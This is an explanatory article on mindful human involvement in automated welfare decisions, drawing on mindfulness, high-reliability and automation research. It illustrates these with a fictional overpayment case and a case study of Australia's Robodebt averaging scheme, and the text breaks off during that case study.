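# Mindful human involvement in automated administrative decisions

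## What mindful human involvement means

An administrative decision is a public body's decision about one person's entitlement, debt, penalty or service, such as whether someone qualifies for a disability pension or has to repay part of an unemployment benefit. Many agencies now use automated decision-making (ADM), in which software makes the decision or a large part of it. The software can be anything from a fixed rule that compares two numbers to a machine-learning model. People usually remain somewhere in the process. Their involvement is mindful when they attend to the particulars of the case, can notice that the standard treatment does not fit, and can act on it. Nominal involvement may look much the same on an organisation chart, but the person lacks the information, time, skill or authority to change the result.

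### A suspected overpayment, step by step

For example, a woman loses her job in July and claims unemployment payments for six months. In January she finds work in a café, tells the agency and stops claiming. She earns $26,000 by the end of the tax year in June. Later, the agency's computer compares the agency's records with the tax office's and finds a discrepancy. She declared no earnings to the agency, but the tax office has a record of $26,000. The agency suspects that it overpaid her.

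The woman and her figures are fictitious, but the procedure has a real model. Until 2016, caseworkers at Centrelink, the Australian agency that pays social security benefits, checked the output of a data match by hand and contacted the recipient or the employer before they raised a debt, as Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe in *Algorithmic decision-making and system destructiveness* (2021). (A caseworker is an official who gathers facts on, assesses or decides individual cases.)

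The data match establishes only that two databases differ. A caseworker who opens both records may see at once that the café where the woman said she was going to work and the holding company that reported her wages are the same business. A program that compares names letter by letter treats them as two employers and flags an undeclared income. In Centrelink's data, the same employer could appear under different names, sometimes only because of a spelling mistake.

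The file shows that the payments stopped in January, and why. Software that has only an annual total cannot establish whether the wages and the benefit ever overlapped, because the total has no dates. A caseworker checking the file can see that the two probably did not overlap, and can work out what to ask.

Then somebody rings the woman or the café. A few dated payslips would settle the matter. The call may also reveal things the database has no field for, such as that the employer paid several weeks' wages late and in one lump sum, that the woman is ill, or that she misunderstood the question.

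A wrong assumption in the calculation can produce a false debt. Suppose the rules let a person earn $150 a fortnight without penalty and take away 50 cents of benefit for every dollar above that. The woman earned nothing while she was on benefit, so she owes nothing. Software with only her annual total might spread it evenly over the year. $26,000 over 26 fortnights is $1,000 a fortnight, which is $850 over the limit and cuts the benefit by $425. Over the 13 fortnights for which she claimed, that makes a debt of $5,525. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes steady earnings, and anyone who has read the file can see that hers were not steady. Averaging can also miss reductions that should apply. Somebody on benefit who earns $300 every second fortnight should lose $75 each time, but their average is $150, so the software would calculate no reduction.

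When deciding the case, a caseworker can conclude that the evidence does not settle whether there is a debt. A program that returns a figure for every case cannot return that result unless someone has programmed it to. Writing the notice gives a caseworker another chance to catch the error, because they may find that they cannot explain how the agency arrived at $5,525, whereas a template is sent without anyone having to explain the figure. If the woman asks for a review and sends her payslips, running the program again on the same inputs would only produce $5,525 again, but a reviewer can cancel the debt and may also suspect that other people who worked for half the year have received the same letter.

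Researchers in artificial intelligence use the term "frame problem" for a program's inability to reliably detect or respond to situations its designers did not prepare it for. Salovaara, Lyytinen and Penttinen (2019), in *High Reliability in Digital Organizing*, apply the idea to organisations whose core work runs on software. They extend it to machine learning, arguing that a trained model stays within its data and its goal. This extension is less convincing now that language models can make some sense of a letter no designer foresaw, but the frame problem still fully applies to a program that divides an annual figure by 26. Salovaara and colleagues also describe human limits. People can respond to context "at least in principle", but they get stuck in routines and are slow.

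### Software that supports a decision and software that makes it

One way to tell whether software is making a decision or supporting one that people make is to ask what would happen if every caseworker went home. If a debt letter would still go out, and the debt would stand unless the recipient disproved it, the software is making the decision. It is supporting the decision if nothing further would happen to the recipient until somebody came back.

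The test has an awkward middle. An agency can require a caseworker to press "approve" on every debt, so that nothing leaves an empty office, and still arrange the work so that nobody ever presses anything else. What matters then is whether caseworkers can override the software, which means replacing its result with a different one. A count of overrides will not answer that question alone. Few overrides may mean that the software is nearly always right, or that staff cannot tell when it is wrong, or that they can tell and have no way to correct it. (Courts and legislators have their own tests of whether a human took part in a decision. The sense here is organisational.)

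Agencies move from one arrangement to the other through process redesign, in which managers change who does which step, in what order, and with what information and authority. This does not require better software. Centrelink's caseworkers had used data matching for years to find people who might owe money. The 2016 redesign removed the checks and calls that used to follow a match.

### Where the phrase comes from

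That redesign produced Robodebt, the popular name for Australia's automated recovery of supposed welfare debts. The phrase "mindful human involvement" comes from *Algorithmic decision-making and system destructiveness*, a study of Robodebt by Rinta-Kahila and colleagues. They conclude that managers' process design choices "removed the mindful human involvement that had previously characterised" the raising of debts, and turned the software from a decision-support tool into the main decision-maker.

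The paper does not define "mindful human involvement". Its evidence is 114 public documents, with no observation of caseworkers at work, so "mindful" is an inference from what the older procedure required of staff. That inference may be slightly generous, because according to a footnote, the older process also averaged incomes as a last resort, when neither the recipient nor the employer could supply better information.

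Still, the word can be traced through Rinta-Kahila and colleagues' citations to the organisational theorist Karl Weick and the psychologist Ellen Langer, who together supply the parts of a definition. Elsewhere in the paper, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues write that algorithms lack the mindful, context-sensitive processing that humans are capable of, citing Salovaara, Lyytinen and Penttinen, who build on Weick. Two years later, in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) described mindfulness as a state of alertness, dynamic awareness and attention to detail, citing Langer.

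Langer's concept is about individuals. In *Mindful Learning* she describes being mindful as "the simple act of drawing novel distinctions", which makes people more sensitive to context and perspective. In the overpayment case, the relevant distinction is between wages earned during the benefit period and wages earned after it. A later definition of hers, quoted in *Walking the line* (Lichtner, Karanasios and Iannacci, 2023), adds that rules and routines guide a mindful person without governing them. A mindless person settles on one meaning for a piece of information and stops looking for others, as when a caseworker takes a mismatch between databases to be undeclared income.

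Lichtner and colleagues studied how clinicians in a British hospital used an electronic prescribing system. They needed something they could observe, so they reduced Langer's definition to "questioning the information", meaning that the user asks whether what is on the screen is right. This definition works well for benefit cases, but it leaves out whether someone who questions a debt can do anything about it.

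Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and others included action in collective mindfulness, their organisational version of the concept, which they developed from studies of organisations that rarely have serious accidents despite dangerous work. Lichtner and Westbrook (2019), in *Collective Mindfulness and Processes of Sensemaking*, quote their definition of it as a quality of organisational attention that makes people more likely to "notice unique details or situations and act upon them". The theory, which has five processes, draws on Langer but places attention in the way people work together rather than in the individual mind. An office with attentive staff can therefore still be inattentive if what one of them notices never reaches anybody else. Lichtner and Westbrook report that, as of 2019, there was no evidence that individual mindfulness directly produces collective mindfulness.

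The hospital study suggests one way people can be involved in a routine without being mindful. When many people share the work, each may leave the questioning to somebody else or to a later moment. The same could happen in a benefits agency. The person who handles the data match might assume that a colleague will phone the woman, and the person who sends the notice might assume that a colleague already has.

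Neither concept means meditation. Langer writes of mindfulness "achieved without meditation", and Lichtner and Westbrook state that their subject is something else. Psychologists disagree about how closely Langer's concept is related to the Buddhist-inspired one, but the answer doesn't matter for caseworkers. *Reconsidering the Exclusion of Langerian Mindfulness*, a commentary on a 2025 review, holds that the two may be connected but are still worth distinguishing in research.

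A more important disagreement is over what makes people use technology mindfully. Some researchers treat mindfulness as largely a personal trait, though one that training can alter. If they are right, an agency that wants mindful involvement should look first at whom it hires and how it trains them. Lichtner and colleagues found that the design of the software and of the task, a person's experience, the division of work and the situation at hand could each make clinicians more or less likely to question the information. Their study covered only one hospital, so it cannot settle the matter. But if the arrangement of the work has this much influence, managers can remove mindful involvement without replacing any staff, which is roughly what Rinta-Kahila and colleagues think happened at Centrelink.

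### Five conditions

To be mindfully involved in a decision, caseworkers need time, competence, information about the case, authority to change the result, and feedback on past decisions. This list is a synthesis of the research above, none of which sets it out in this form. The items could also be divided differently, since feedback, for instance, is partly a means to competence.

Caseworkers first need information, because they can't question a figure without something to compare it with. They need the underlying records and some explanation of how the software got from them to the result. If the screen shows "$5,525 owed", with no dates and no mention of averaging, a caseworker can do little except confirm the sum.

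Caseworkers need time to follow up on what they notice, even if noticing takes no extra effort. Langer holds that attention takes no more mental effort than inattention, and Lichtner and colleagues repeat the point, adding that mindless work is not necessarily faster. But following up can mean ringing an employer and waiting for payslips. If a daily target allows three minutes a case, a caseworker who suspects that two listed employers are really one will approve the debt anyway.

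Competence includes knowing the benefit rules and having seen enough ordinary cases to notice an odd one. In the hospital, knowing the usual doses made an unusual one noticeable. Such knowledge can fade once software takes over the task, which Rinta-Kahila and colleagues call skill erosion. They studied an accounting firm whose staff had relied on automated functions for years. When the firm changed to a less automated program, the staff found they could no longer carry out one of their own accounting processes. Workers and managers may not notice the loss while it is happening. An official who has never worked out an entitlement by hand may sign off the woman's debt because the calculation looks like all the others.

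Authority means the power to override a result, and the lesser powers to hold a case back or ask for more evidence. It probably affects what people notice as well as what they do, since Lichtner and colleagues, following Weick, treat the range of actions open to people as one of the things that shape their attention. According to a union submission quoted in *Algorithmic decision-making and system destructiveness*, Robodebt staff often could not resolve discrepancies because they "were not allowed to rectify errors".

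Feedback is the easiest condition for an agency to forget, because a single case can be completed without it. Caseworkers who never learn which of their decisions were overturned on review cannot tell a good suspicion from a bad one, and the people who maintain the software have no reason to change it. If a tribunal cancels the woman's debt and nobody tells the caseworker who approved it, the caseworker may approve the next debt like it.

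Strength in one condition does not make up for the lack of another. A caseworker who has authority but lacks information has to guess, and an expert who spots an error cannot correct it without authority. Even a caseworker who meets all five conditions can approve a wrong debt by not paying attention. The conditions make it possible to catch errors, but how often people do so is an empirical question.

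## Theories of why attentive staff catch errors

The most developed account of how staff catch errors together is the theory of collective mindfulness, which Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld set out in *Organizing for High Reliability* (1999). They looked for the source of reliability in what people do from moment to moment rather than in the organisation's structure. Each of the theory's five processes has a counterpart in a benefits agency.

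### Five processes of collective mindfulness

Preoccupation with failure means that staff always suspect something may be going wrong, and treat small failures and near misses as possible signs of a bigger problem. Suppose a reviewer cancels the café worker's $5,525 debt after reading her payslips. An agency that cares only about money recovered will close the file, but in an agency preoccupied with failure, somebody will ask how many other people who worked for half the year got the same letter, and pull twenty files to find out.

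Staff who are reluctant to simplify keep questioning a case after it has been labelled. If "undeclared income" is the only code on the form for a mismatch, staff will also use it for misspelt employers and wages earned after the claim, and within a few months managers' statistics will overstate how common undeclared income is.

Sensitivity to operations means keeping an up-to-date picture of the whole process, including how one person's step affects the next. For example, the caseworker who runs the data match may know that the tax office sent its file late this month, so many mismatches are due only to timing, and the phone staff may know that callers keep misunderstanding the same question. The people who send the notices need to know both.

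Commitment to resilience starts with accepting that some errors will get through whatever anyone does. The agency therefore needs several ways to recover, such as suspending collection on a batch of doubtful debts, paying refunds quickly, and finding enough people who can still work out an entitlement by hand. An agency that has put all its resources into prevention may have no procedure for refunds.

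Deference to expertise means that whoever knows most about a problem decides it, regardless of rank. A junior caseworker who once ran the payroll for a restaurant chain may understand casual wages better than her manager does, so the manager sends her the doubtful restaurant cases and accepts her answers. Salovaara and colleagues call this process "under-specification of structures", a name that emphasizes leaving open who will take charge.

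### From flight decks to benefit offices

The research behind the theory began at the University of California, Berkeley, in the mid-1980s. Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that she, Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin were interested in catastrophes that seemed to have organisational causes, and that Weick soon joined them. Researchers in this tradition studied aircraft carriers, air-traffic control and nuclear power plants. Such organisations can't rely on trial and error to learn, because a single error may be catastrophic.

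Errors at benefits agencies develop more slowly than errors on an aircraft carrier, which helps because nobody has to decide in seconds and an agency can reverse most of its decisions. But slow errors are also easy to miss. Everyone on a carrier's deck knows at once when a plane misses the arresting cable, whereas an agency can overlook a payment from someone who never owed the debt, because it looks exactly like a correct payment in the accounts.

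The errors also harm people outside the agency. An aircraft carrier's crew share the danger they are trying to prevent, whereas a caseworker who approves a false debt loses nothing. The agency learns of the error only if the person charged understands the letter, suspects that it is wrong, knows that she can object, and does so. Staff in high-reliability organisations also put reliability ahead of efficiency. A benefits agency could do the same, but its managers may have savings targets, and putting savings first will not cause a physical disaster.

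Hospitals are a closer comparison because errors there also mostly harm people other than the staff. Lichtner and Westbrook describe a survey of nurses in 95 units across 10 hospitals, in which units that scored higher on mindful organising had significantly fewer medication errors and patient falls. Staffing might explain this correlation, since a well-staffed ward might both score higher and make fewer errors. Lichtner and Westbrook knew of no study that had introduced mindful organising and tested its effects. The comparison is also limited because a caseworker may never hear about a wrong debt again, whereas a nurse is likely to find out that a patient has fallen.

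The sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, argued that in complex systems with tightly connected parts, small failures will sooner or later combine into a large one, however good the management. He recommended looser connections. According to *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020), Dutch agencies have instead become more tightly connected. The tax authority's figure for a citizen's income goes into a national database, and other agencies use it to decide on means-tested benefits, mostly without checking it. When an official retracts a decision, some of the systems cannot delete the old entry and can only attach a note that it was wrong.

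The five processes are therefore a reasonably good list of things to look for in a benefits office. There is much less reason to assume that they will arise there on their own, or that an office that adopts them will make as few errors as a good flight deck crew.

### Requisite variety and the frame problem

Another argument for keeping caseworkers involved rests on the law of requisite variety rather than on danger. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics, formulated this law in the 1950s. Under this law, a system can control its environment only if it can respond in as many ways as the environment can vary. In the simplest case, D different disturbances can occur and the system has R responses. If no response produces the same outcome for two different disturbances, there will be at least D/R different outcomes. To get the one desired outcome every time, R must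 be at least as large as D.

Suppose a mismatch in wage records has six possible causes, and each needs its own remedy, such as raising a debt, merging two employer names or asking for dated payslips. Software that can only send a debt notice has the right remedy for just one of them. If the software can also refer cases to a caseworker who has the other five remedies, the agency can deal with all six causes. If a manager then forbids caseworkers to phone employers or correct records, the agency loses most of its variety of responses, even though it has the same number of staff.

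Only differences between cases that call for different treatment matter, and legislators can reduce those. A flat payment for every child, for example, requires far fewer responses than a payment that depends on fortnightly wages. Having enough responses available is necessary for handling cases correctly but not sufficient, since a caseworker with six remedies can still pick the wrong one.

Picking the right one requires working out what has happened, which raises the frame problem. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes introduced it in 1969 as a difficulty in logic. A program that reasons about an action has to represent both what the action changes and what it leaves unchanged, and the list of unchanged things has no obvious end. Philosophers such as Daniel Dennett broadened the problem to ask how a program could find the few relevant facts about a situation without first considering all the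 countless others.

Salovaara and colleagues, who use the broader version, argue that programmers can keep adding rules but will never remove the limit. Suppose the programmers learn that some employers pay late and in a lump sum, so they add a field for the date on which the wages fell due. The next month, a man gets a job using the café worker's tax number. The program has no field for this, so it attributes his wages to her. A caseworker may never have met such a case either. But if the file mentions that the woman had a broken leg that month, the caseworker may wonder how she was loading lorries, even though nobody had listed broken legs as relevant to wages.

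Designers can program the software to pass unusual cases to people. Zouridis and colleagues report that the computer made 77% of decisions in the Dutch child benefit scheme in 2014. Civil servants made the rest, either because the system had tagged the case as a possible fraud risk or because it had an international element and the database lacked the necessary information. This arrangement is sensible, but it works only for the kinds of unusual case that somebody thought to flag. No civil servant will see a domestic case with complete data that is wrong in some unforeseen way.

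The human tendency to get stuck in routines is called the entrenchment problem. Salovaara and colleagues cite research suggesting that more varied and changeable work counteracts it. If so, an agency that gives caseworkers only one type of case all day may be training them to follow routines as rigidly as the program does.

### The ironies of automation

If software handles the ordinary cases, people need to be good at handling the rest. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) explained why automation tends to make them worse at it. She wrote about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits.

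Bainbridge observed that designers may automate because they consider human operators unreliable, but that designers make errors too. Designers also leave the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks that they could not work out how to automate, and possibly nobody has thought about how to support the person doing them. The operator mostly has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

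Taking over from an automated system requires skill, which fades without practice. People learn how a process behaves only through use and feedback, and they retrieve that knowledge less efficiently if they rarely need it. Bainbridge was concerned that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Operators also tend to take over when something is already wrong, so they need more skill than usual.

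Watching an automated system is also hard. Psychologists had found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can alert operators to problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. A manager can make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does it faster, operators can't check its working as it runs and can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", as managers may have installed the computer precisely because they thought human judgement inadequate.

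Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, reviewed 52 papers on people's interaction with automation to find out how much of this applies to office work. Much of the research concerned the control of complex technical systems, often in emergencies, and they warn against applying it directly to offices, though they think skill decay is plausible there. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe an actual case, in which accountants could no longer carry out one of their own processes.

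Other ironies of automation are weaker in an office. Operators in manually controlled plants sometimes arrived fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, which someone taking over in an emergency cannot do. A caseworker has time, because a benefit file can wait until tomorrow. A caseworker can also check the $5,525 with a calculator, so monitoring a simple rule is possible if the screen shows the inputs. Monitoring a risk score that combines hundreds of variables would be much harder. Approving debts also gives caseworkers something to do every few minutes, unlike watching a still dial, which should help them stay vigilant. But after two hundred debts that looked right, they may not read the next one very carefully.

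Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impossible. A benefits agency could do something similar by having caseworkers decide a sample of cases before they see the software's result. Bainbridge also said that if operators have to monitor the details of the computer's decisions, the computer should use methods and a speed they can follow, even if that makes it less efficient. She thought the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators so rarely have to intervene.

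### Discretion moves to the system designers

Somebody still exercises judgement in an automated agency, though it may no longer be the caseworker. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, traced who took over that judgement in two Dutch examples, student grants and traffic fines. They started from political scientist Michael Lipsky's idea of street-level bureaucrats, public employees who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion in how they apply the rules.

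Dutch student grant officials once had a lot of discretion. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and sometimes rang students to ask how they were doing. Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print decisions. But automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, and by the early 1980s the officials did little more than press a button to accept the computer's proposal. Under a new law in 1986, they were replaced by staff who processed forms. The computer then made and printed the decisions, and a person assessed an application only if the student formally objected.

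Traffic fines changed faster. Until 1990, a police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, a prosecutor could lower the fine or drop the case, and a judge might still hear the case. The 1990 system replaced this, in most cases, with a camera, a database and a fixed penalty. The new law no longer allowed a prosecutor to reduce the fine if the driver proved that a road sign had been missing.

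Bovens and Zouridis call an agency "street-level" if case managers make the decisions. In a "screen-level" agency, officials still handle cases, but they work through computer forms and decision trees that leave them little choice. In a "system-level" agency, nobody handles an individual case unless the citizen complains or objects. The system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts now have the discretion, since they have to decide what a vague legal term means before they can program it. In the student grant system, they turned the rules on travel expenses into an algorithm, and an administrative court later rejected their interpretation.

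This also changes the pattern of errors. A caseworker who misreads a rule gets her own cases wrong, and the error may come to light when a colleague decides a similar case differently. If a designer misreads the rule, the program gets every case under it wrong in the same way, so comparing cases won't reveal the error. Of the two, only the caseworker meets the woman from the café, and caseworkers cannot change the program.

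Bovens and Zouridis limited their argument to large agencies that make thousands of routine legal decisions, and found it most plausible where the law already has an if/then form. Later research, which Zouridis and colleagues review, supports them only in part. Inspectors and other front-line staff kept some discretion, for instance in how they entered information, and one study concluded that computers had hidden discretion rather than moved it. But Zouridis and colleagues found that in two Dutch agencies even the IT experts could not isolate the decision rules from software that had grown over many years. A caseworker there who suspected a faulty rule would have had trouble finding anyone who could show them the rule.

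Bovens and Zouridis propose to counter what they call digital rigidity with hardship clauses, which would let citizens point to circumstances the algorithm doesn't cover, and with panels of clients who help refine the system. They also want agencies to publish their decision trees. All of these measures would bring information about individual cases back to people who can change the rules.

### A simple model of errors and review

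Some arithmetic helps to show how much case-by-case review can achieve. Suppose software produces N results, of which a share e are wrong. Caseworkers review a share r of all results, chosen at random, and recognise and correct a share d of the wrong ones they see (d is the detection rate). They catch N·e·r·d errors, so the number of wrong results that survive is

N·e·(1 − r·d).

Reviewers also make mistakes of their own. If they wrongly change a share f of the correct results they look at, they add

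N·(1 − e)·r·f

new errors. Take hypothetical figures of 10,000 cases, a 10% error rate, review of every case, a detection rate of 70%, and 2% of correct results wrongly changed. The software gets 1,000 cases wrong, and reviewers catch 700 of them and miss 300. They also spoil 180 of the 9,000 correct results, which makes 480 wrong outcomes in all.

Now suppose the agency stops reviewing cases and raises their number to 400,000. It will have 40,000 wrong outcomes, about 83 times as many as before. Most of the increase comes from the higher volume rather than the loss of review.

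| Cases | Every case reviewed | No review |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 480 wrong | 1,000 wrong |
| 400,000 | 19,200 wrong | 40,000 wrong |

The higher volume multiplies the errors by 40, and the loss of review multiplies them by just over 2. Even with full review of the same quality, the larger programme would have produced 19,200 wrong outcomes.

In practice, the two are connected, because staff can review only so many cases. If the agency keeps its original reviewers, who can still review only 10,000 cases, r falls to 2.5%. They still prevent 520 wrong outcomes, but 39,480 remain. Manual work also limits how many decisions an agency can send out.

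van der Aalst, Reijers and colleagues (2025), in *Process Mindlessness*, make the same point about artificial intelligence. In their example, a municipal worker might send 20 personalised letters a day, while an AI-powered bot could send thousands and shift the burden to the people who receive them. At 20 letters a day, 400,000 letters would take one worker 20,000 working days. They call the removal of such limits "blasting". Their other two complaints are "bloating", the production of more text than anyone can read, and "blurring", in which someone converts structured records into text and bases a decision on whatever a language model generates from it.

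An editorial in an information systems journal uses "process mindlessness" to mean applying AI without considering the overall process. This sense differs from Langer's and Weick's because it describes how an organisation decides what to automate, and it can occur even when all the staff are paying close attention. The editorial relies on examples such as committee papers and peer review, and has no data on how often such cases occur.

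Review does harm when reviewers introduce more errors than they correct, which happens when e·d is less than (1 − e)·f. If reviewers detect 70% of errors and wrongly change 2% of correct results, review helps only when the software is wrong in more than about 2.8% of cases. If it is wrong in only 2%, reviewing all 10,000 cases raises the number of wrong outcomes from 200 to 256. An agency with accurate software should therefore concentrate its review on cases that are more likely to be wrong, if it can identify them.

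The model leaves out a good deal. It counts a wrongly cancelled debt and a wrongly raised one as equal, although the second may cost someone their rent. It also assumes that d is the same for every error, whereas reviewers may catch nearly all spelling mistakes and almost no cases of false averaging. (Researchers estimate detection rates from experiments and decision records.)

More importantly, the model assumes that nobody learns from the errors they find. Suppose that in the programme of 400,000 cases, somebody notices after the first 5,000 that the debts of people who worked part of the year are wrong, and the agency corrects the rule, which cuts the error rate from 10% to 2%. With no other review, there would be 8,400 wrong outcomes in total, fewer than half of the 19,200 that remain when staff check every case but never report a pattern. If many errors share a cause, what caseworkers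 notice prevents far more errors when it reaches the people who maintain the software. This is a good reason to take preoccupation with failure seriously, even in offices where mistakes don't cause physical accidents.

### The case for consistency

The older, manual procedures also had faults. Dutch grant officials gave women students less money on the grounds that women could sew their own clothes. Bovens and Zouridis describe a department head who saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education. These officials were paying attention to individual cases, but their discretion let them act on prejudice or a chance observation, and another student in the same situation might have received a full grant.

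Zouridis and colleagues conclude that automation has made large agencies more equitable as well as faster, because the biases of individual officials no longer affect decisions. The stories about clothes and cars show that arbitrary decisions happened, but not how often, and they come from a time when Dutch officials worked with few detailed rules and little outside control. Still, citizens have good reason to want decisions that do not depend on which official handles their case.

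Automation does not always make decisions consistent. *Bureaucratic routines and error management in algorithmic systems* (Pääkkönen, 2021) draws on Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality* to discuss the system that Los Angeles introduced to match homeless people with housing. An algorithm scored applicants on their answers to a standard survey. Some agencies conducted the interviews in formal settings, and others in shelters where applicants knew the staff and were more willing to talk about drug use or violence. The same person could therefore get a low score at one agency and a high one at another. Staff also disagreed about what the scores meant. In some areas, a high score more or less guaranteed a flat, while in others staff took it as a sign that the applicant could not live independently, and refused. The software scored identical answers identically, but decisions were inconsistent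 because people collected the answers and interpreted the scores.

Consistency also depends on what the agency records. A program that has only annual totals treats the café worker like someone who earned $26,000 evenly over the year, and raises a false debt against her. Pääkkönen's example of a medical algorithm shows that the records used can also produce bias. The algorithm used patients' past treatment costs to predict who would need care. Because not everyone had had equal access to treatment, its predictions would be racially biased even if no official was prejudiced.

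Another defence of routine is that it can leave more attention for unusual cases. In *Crossing an Apparent Chasm*, Levinthal and Rerup (2006) tried to connect research on mindfulness with older work on routine-driven behaviour. Their view, as Weick and Sutcliffe describe it in their reply, *Mindfulness and the Quality of Organizational Attention*, is that mindfulness partly means recognising which existing routine fits the situation. If that is right, routine and attention can support each other. A caseworker who settles nine ordinary claims by routine has more time for the tenth. Weick and Sutcliffe put more weight on questioning existing categories and relying on them less. If an employer's name is misspelt, a caseworker who follows Levinthal and Rerup would choose the right code for a mismatch, and one who follows Weick and Sutcliffe might also ask why the form has no code for misspellings.

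Automating the ordinary cases should therefore help, as long as somebody can tell which ones are ordinary. A study of Dutch expert systems by Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson (2000), which Bovens and Zouridis cite, offers some evidence for and against this. Legal quality rose strongly when the software supported the whole decision. Most of the errors occurred where it supported only part and officials relied on it too heavily for the rest. In a footnote, Bovens and Zouridis suggest that the worst of their three types of agency may be the screen-level agency, where an official still handles each case but mostly follows the computer.

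## The Robodebt case study: a process redesigned without caseworkers

In 2014, Centrelink's data matching found far more mismatches than its caseworkers could check. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation into six people involved in Robodebt, includes an internal email with the figures. For the 2013–14 tax year, 260,000 people had a mismatch, and the Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, had enough staff to review about 30,000 of them. Another 866,857 mismatches from the three previous tax years were still waiting for review.

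The email outlined a new kind of review, in which the department would calculate debts automatically from the tax office's figures "without verification from employers". Caseworkers would still investigate the highest-risk cases in the old way. A senior manager replied that the savings over four years would probably approach A$1 billion.

Earlier that year, a director in the compliance branch had asked why the department needed to verify "trusted third party data". The question was partly reasonable, since the tax office probably knew what most employers had paid over a year. But under benefit law, entitlement depends on what a person earned in each fortnight, which the tax office did not know.

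### The process before and after 2016

The *Report* of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry that heard 115 witnesses, gives the fullest account of what changed. Before Robodebt, caseworkers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. They treated a discrepancy as a reason to investigate. Under Robodebt, the tax office's figure became the main evidence of what someone had earned.

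| Step | Old process | Robodebt's online system |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing cases | Caseworkers take the files most likely to contain a large overpayment | The department sets out to process every mismatch from several tax years |
| Checking the match | A caseworker reads the file | Nobody reads the file before the letter goes out |
| Gathering evidence | The caseworker contacts the recipient and, if necessary, makes the employer supply details | The recipient has to find the evidence and enter it on a website |
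| No satisfactory answer | The caseworker keeps investigating, and averages only as a last resort | The software averages the annual figure and raises a debt |
| Questions from recipients | Staff help to work out the discrepancy | Staff send callers to the website |

Human Services began a limited release of the online system in July 2016 and opened it fully in September, going from a last trial group of about 1,000 people to 20,000 letters a week. Caseworkers used to review that many people in a year. *Algorithmic decision-making and system destructiveness* quotes an Ombudsman's report that the department expected to carry out about 783,000 "interventions" in 2016–17, about 39 times the old number. This comparison makes the new system look more productive than it was, because an intervention used to be an investigation and could now be a letter and a calculation.

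The department's first letters were, as it insisted, requests to explain a discrepancy rather than debt notices. But if the recipient did not reply, or could not produce evidence that the department accepted, a debt followed automatically, with a 10% penalty. The department could then take instalments from the person's benefit, seize a tax refund or refer the debt to collectors. Some people first heard of their debt from a collector, because the letter had gone to an old address or to an online account they no longer opened.

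The design made it hard for recipients to reach a caseworker. The Royal Commission found that the people who set up the system drew on "behavioural insights" and deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters, so that recipients would have to respond online. Recipients had to account for earnings from as long as five years earlier, although the department's own website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Unlike caseworkers, they had no legal power to demand records from an employer.

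The department made these choices deliberately. The predicted savings depended on keeping staff out of most cases, so every telephone call weakened the business case. The department also made mistakes through haste. It had scheduled user testing of the screens for 2017, after the launch, and the software sometimes deleted income that people had already declared or counted the same wages twice when employers' names did not match. Programmers could have fixed these faults without removing averaging.

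### How averaging produced false debts

The café worker in the earlier example owed nothing, but averaging produced a debt of A$5,525 because it spread her A$26,000 of wages over the months when she had no job. Robodebt's penalty would have raised the debt to A$6,077.50.

A caseworker with her payslips would have seen that they were all dated after her benefit stopped. The software could often use a shorter employment period if the employer had reported one, and in her case exact dates would have produced a debt of zero, but employers only had to report the tax year.

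She could also have confirmed the false debt by answering truthfully. The website showed recipients the employer's name, the amount and the period the employer had given. If she had agreed that she earned A$26,000 from that employer in that year, the system would have treated her answer as agreement with the tax data and averaged the amount. The Royal Commission found that people got no warning of this.

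Exact employment dates don't help people whose earnings are irregular. Suppose a man on a benefit of A$500 a fortnight earns A$4,000 in the first of four fortnights, declares it, and earns nothing in the other three. Under the same illustrative rule, which cuts the benefit by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight, he correctly gets no benefit in the first fortnight and A$1,500 over the rest. Averaging assigns him earnings of A$1,000 in each fortnight, which would entitle him to only A$75 each time, or A$300 in all. The software would calculate an overpayment of A$1,200.

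In September 2019, Australia's Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, advised that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person's income was steady over exactly the period the employer had reported. Steady income was a particularly poor assumption for people on unemployment benefit, many of whom have casual jobs with varying hours.

By 27 January 2017, averaging had gone from a last resort to the usual way of calculating debts. According to the department's figures, it was used for 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

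The department had some idea of the effect before the launch. A memo from December 2014, which the National Anti-Corruption Commission describes, recorded that averaging increased debts by 13.06% in an analysis of the old mismatches. That figure does not measure how many people would receive a false debt, because large errors in both directions can partly cancel out and leave a modest overall increase. But somebody could have checked by comparing a few hundred averaged debts with payslips. When the Ombudsman later asked whether the department had modelled how many debts would be too high or too low, it said it had not.

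### The organisational limits study

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues wanted to explain how such a harmful system could start and then continue for years. They analysed 114 documents totalling 684 pages, including inquiry reports, the department's media statements, news articles, and submissions from the staff union, welfare groups and campaigners. They sorted the material into 129 codes, grouped those into 12 themes and then six broader dimensions, and arranged the events into four phases.

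They interviewed no government decision-makers and acknowledge that they had to infer what senior managers were thinking. Their evidence on caseworkers comes largely from the union. The union hears from staff whom the department may prefer not to quote, but its members are not a random sample, and it had its own reasons to object to staffing cuts.

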